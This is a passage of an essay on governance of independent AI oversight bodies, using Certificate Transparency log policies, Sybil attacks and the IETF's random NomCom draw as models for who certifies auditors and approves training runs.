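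Finally, the group must decide in advance what happens when it is no longer independent enough. For example, if a copy of Chrome has gone 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs, it stops requiring receipts and lets users carry on. This prevents an outdated browser from rejecting good websites, but anyone who could block its updates for ten weeks would turn off the check. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Firefox uses the same period and reports finding none in Apple's policy.

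For AI, the better choice depends on which mistake can be undone. A group that has lost its independence should probably stop approving large new training runs, because a delay costs money but nobody can recall a model that has spread. It should still monitor existing systems and keep its power to switch them off. Attackers could exploit either choice. For example, if losing independence stops all new runs, a country that is behind in AI may want to compromise the group solely to delay everyone else.

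### Who certifies the certifiers?

Someone has to map the connections between operators, admit new ones and announce when independence has been lost, and for Chrome that is Google. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new log operator declares that it is organisationally independent of the existing ones and must report any change. Google admits logs at its sole discretion and can remove them at any time, for any reason. The two-operator rule therefore depends on applicants being honest and on a single company enforcing it.

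A dishonest or careless certifier could let in false operators. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack when one actor creates many identities to outvote real participants. John Douceur, who introduced the term in a 2002 paper, argued that such attacks are practically always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. If the rules require five approvals regardless of the group's size, five false operators can approve anything by themselves. If the rules require approval from five-sevenths of all members, an attacker needs eighteen false operators to approve something over the objections of the original seven, but only three to block it.

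AI makes it cheaper to create convincing fake operators. Idowu and colleagues point out that anyone can copy or slightly modify an AI agent at almost no cost. Someone could set up a dozen auditing firms with different names, websites and writing styles, all run by the same software. Requiring human staff, an inspected office and several years of published work would make this more expensive, though a government could probably still afford it.

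Dividing the certifier's power is the obvious answer, and the way it is divided matters.

| Who admits operators | Captures to admit a false one | Captures to keep out an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 1 | 1 |
| Three certifiers, all of which must agree | 3 | 1 |
| Three certifiers, any two of which must agree | 2 | 2 |
| The seven existing operators, by five votes | 5 | 3 |

These figures assume that the certifiers are independent. Letting the operators admit new members looks like the strongest option, and it gives an attacker no easier way to force an approval, since five votes are already enough. But an attacker with five votes could then make a temporary majority permanent by admitting allies. Established operators would also have a say in whether their competitors can join.

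The web has several certifiers, and each decides separately which logs to accept. Apple runs its own log programme, and Wilson (2025), in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, proposed new wording for Mozilla's. Each browser's users still depend on one list, so keeping separate lists limits the damage from a bad one but does not make any of them harder to corrupt. Separate lists also cause friction. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* describes how Apple's and Chrome's requirements diverged in 2021, until a change by Chrome realigned them in April 2022. Separate lists may also have a common source, since Google's *Android Certificate Transparency Policy* takes its criteria for admitting logs from Chrome's.

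Another option is to choose at random. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, draws the voting members of its nominating committee at random from eligible volunteers, with no more than two from the same organisation. According to BTW Media's *The NomCom Lottery and the Insider Pool*, the committee has ten voting members, anyone can repeat the draw, and the community has time to challenge the result. This leaves an official little room for favouritism. It does not stop a Sybil attack, because someone who secretly supplies half of a large pool under different names has about a 38% chance of getting at least six of the ten seats.

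Two-of-three certification by bodies in different countries seems the best compromise for AI operators, provided that each body publishes its map and evidence. Outsiders could then repeat the work, as Mozilla did with StartCom's company records. They would also need some power to act on their findings. Mozilla, Google and Apple could each stop accepting WoSign's certificates without the others' permission. The nearest equivalent for training runs would be to let cloud companies reject approvals from a group that had lost its independence, but those companies could then also stop a customer's run for their own reasons.
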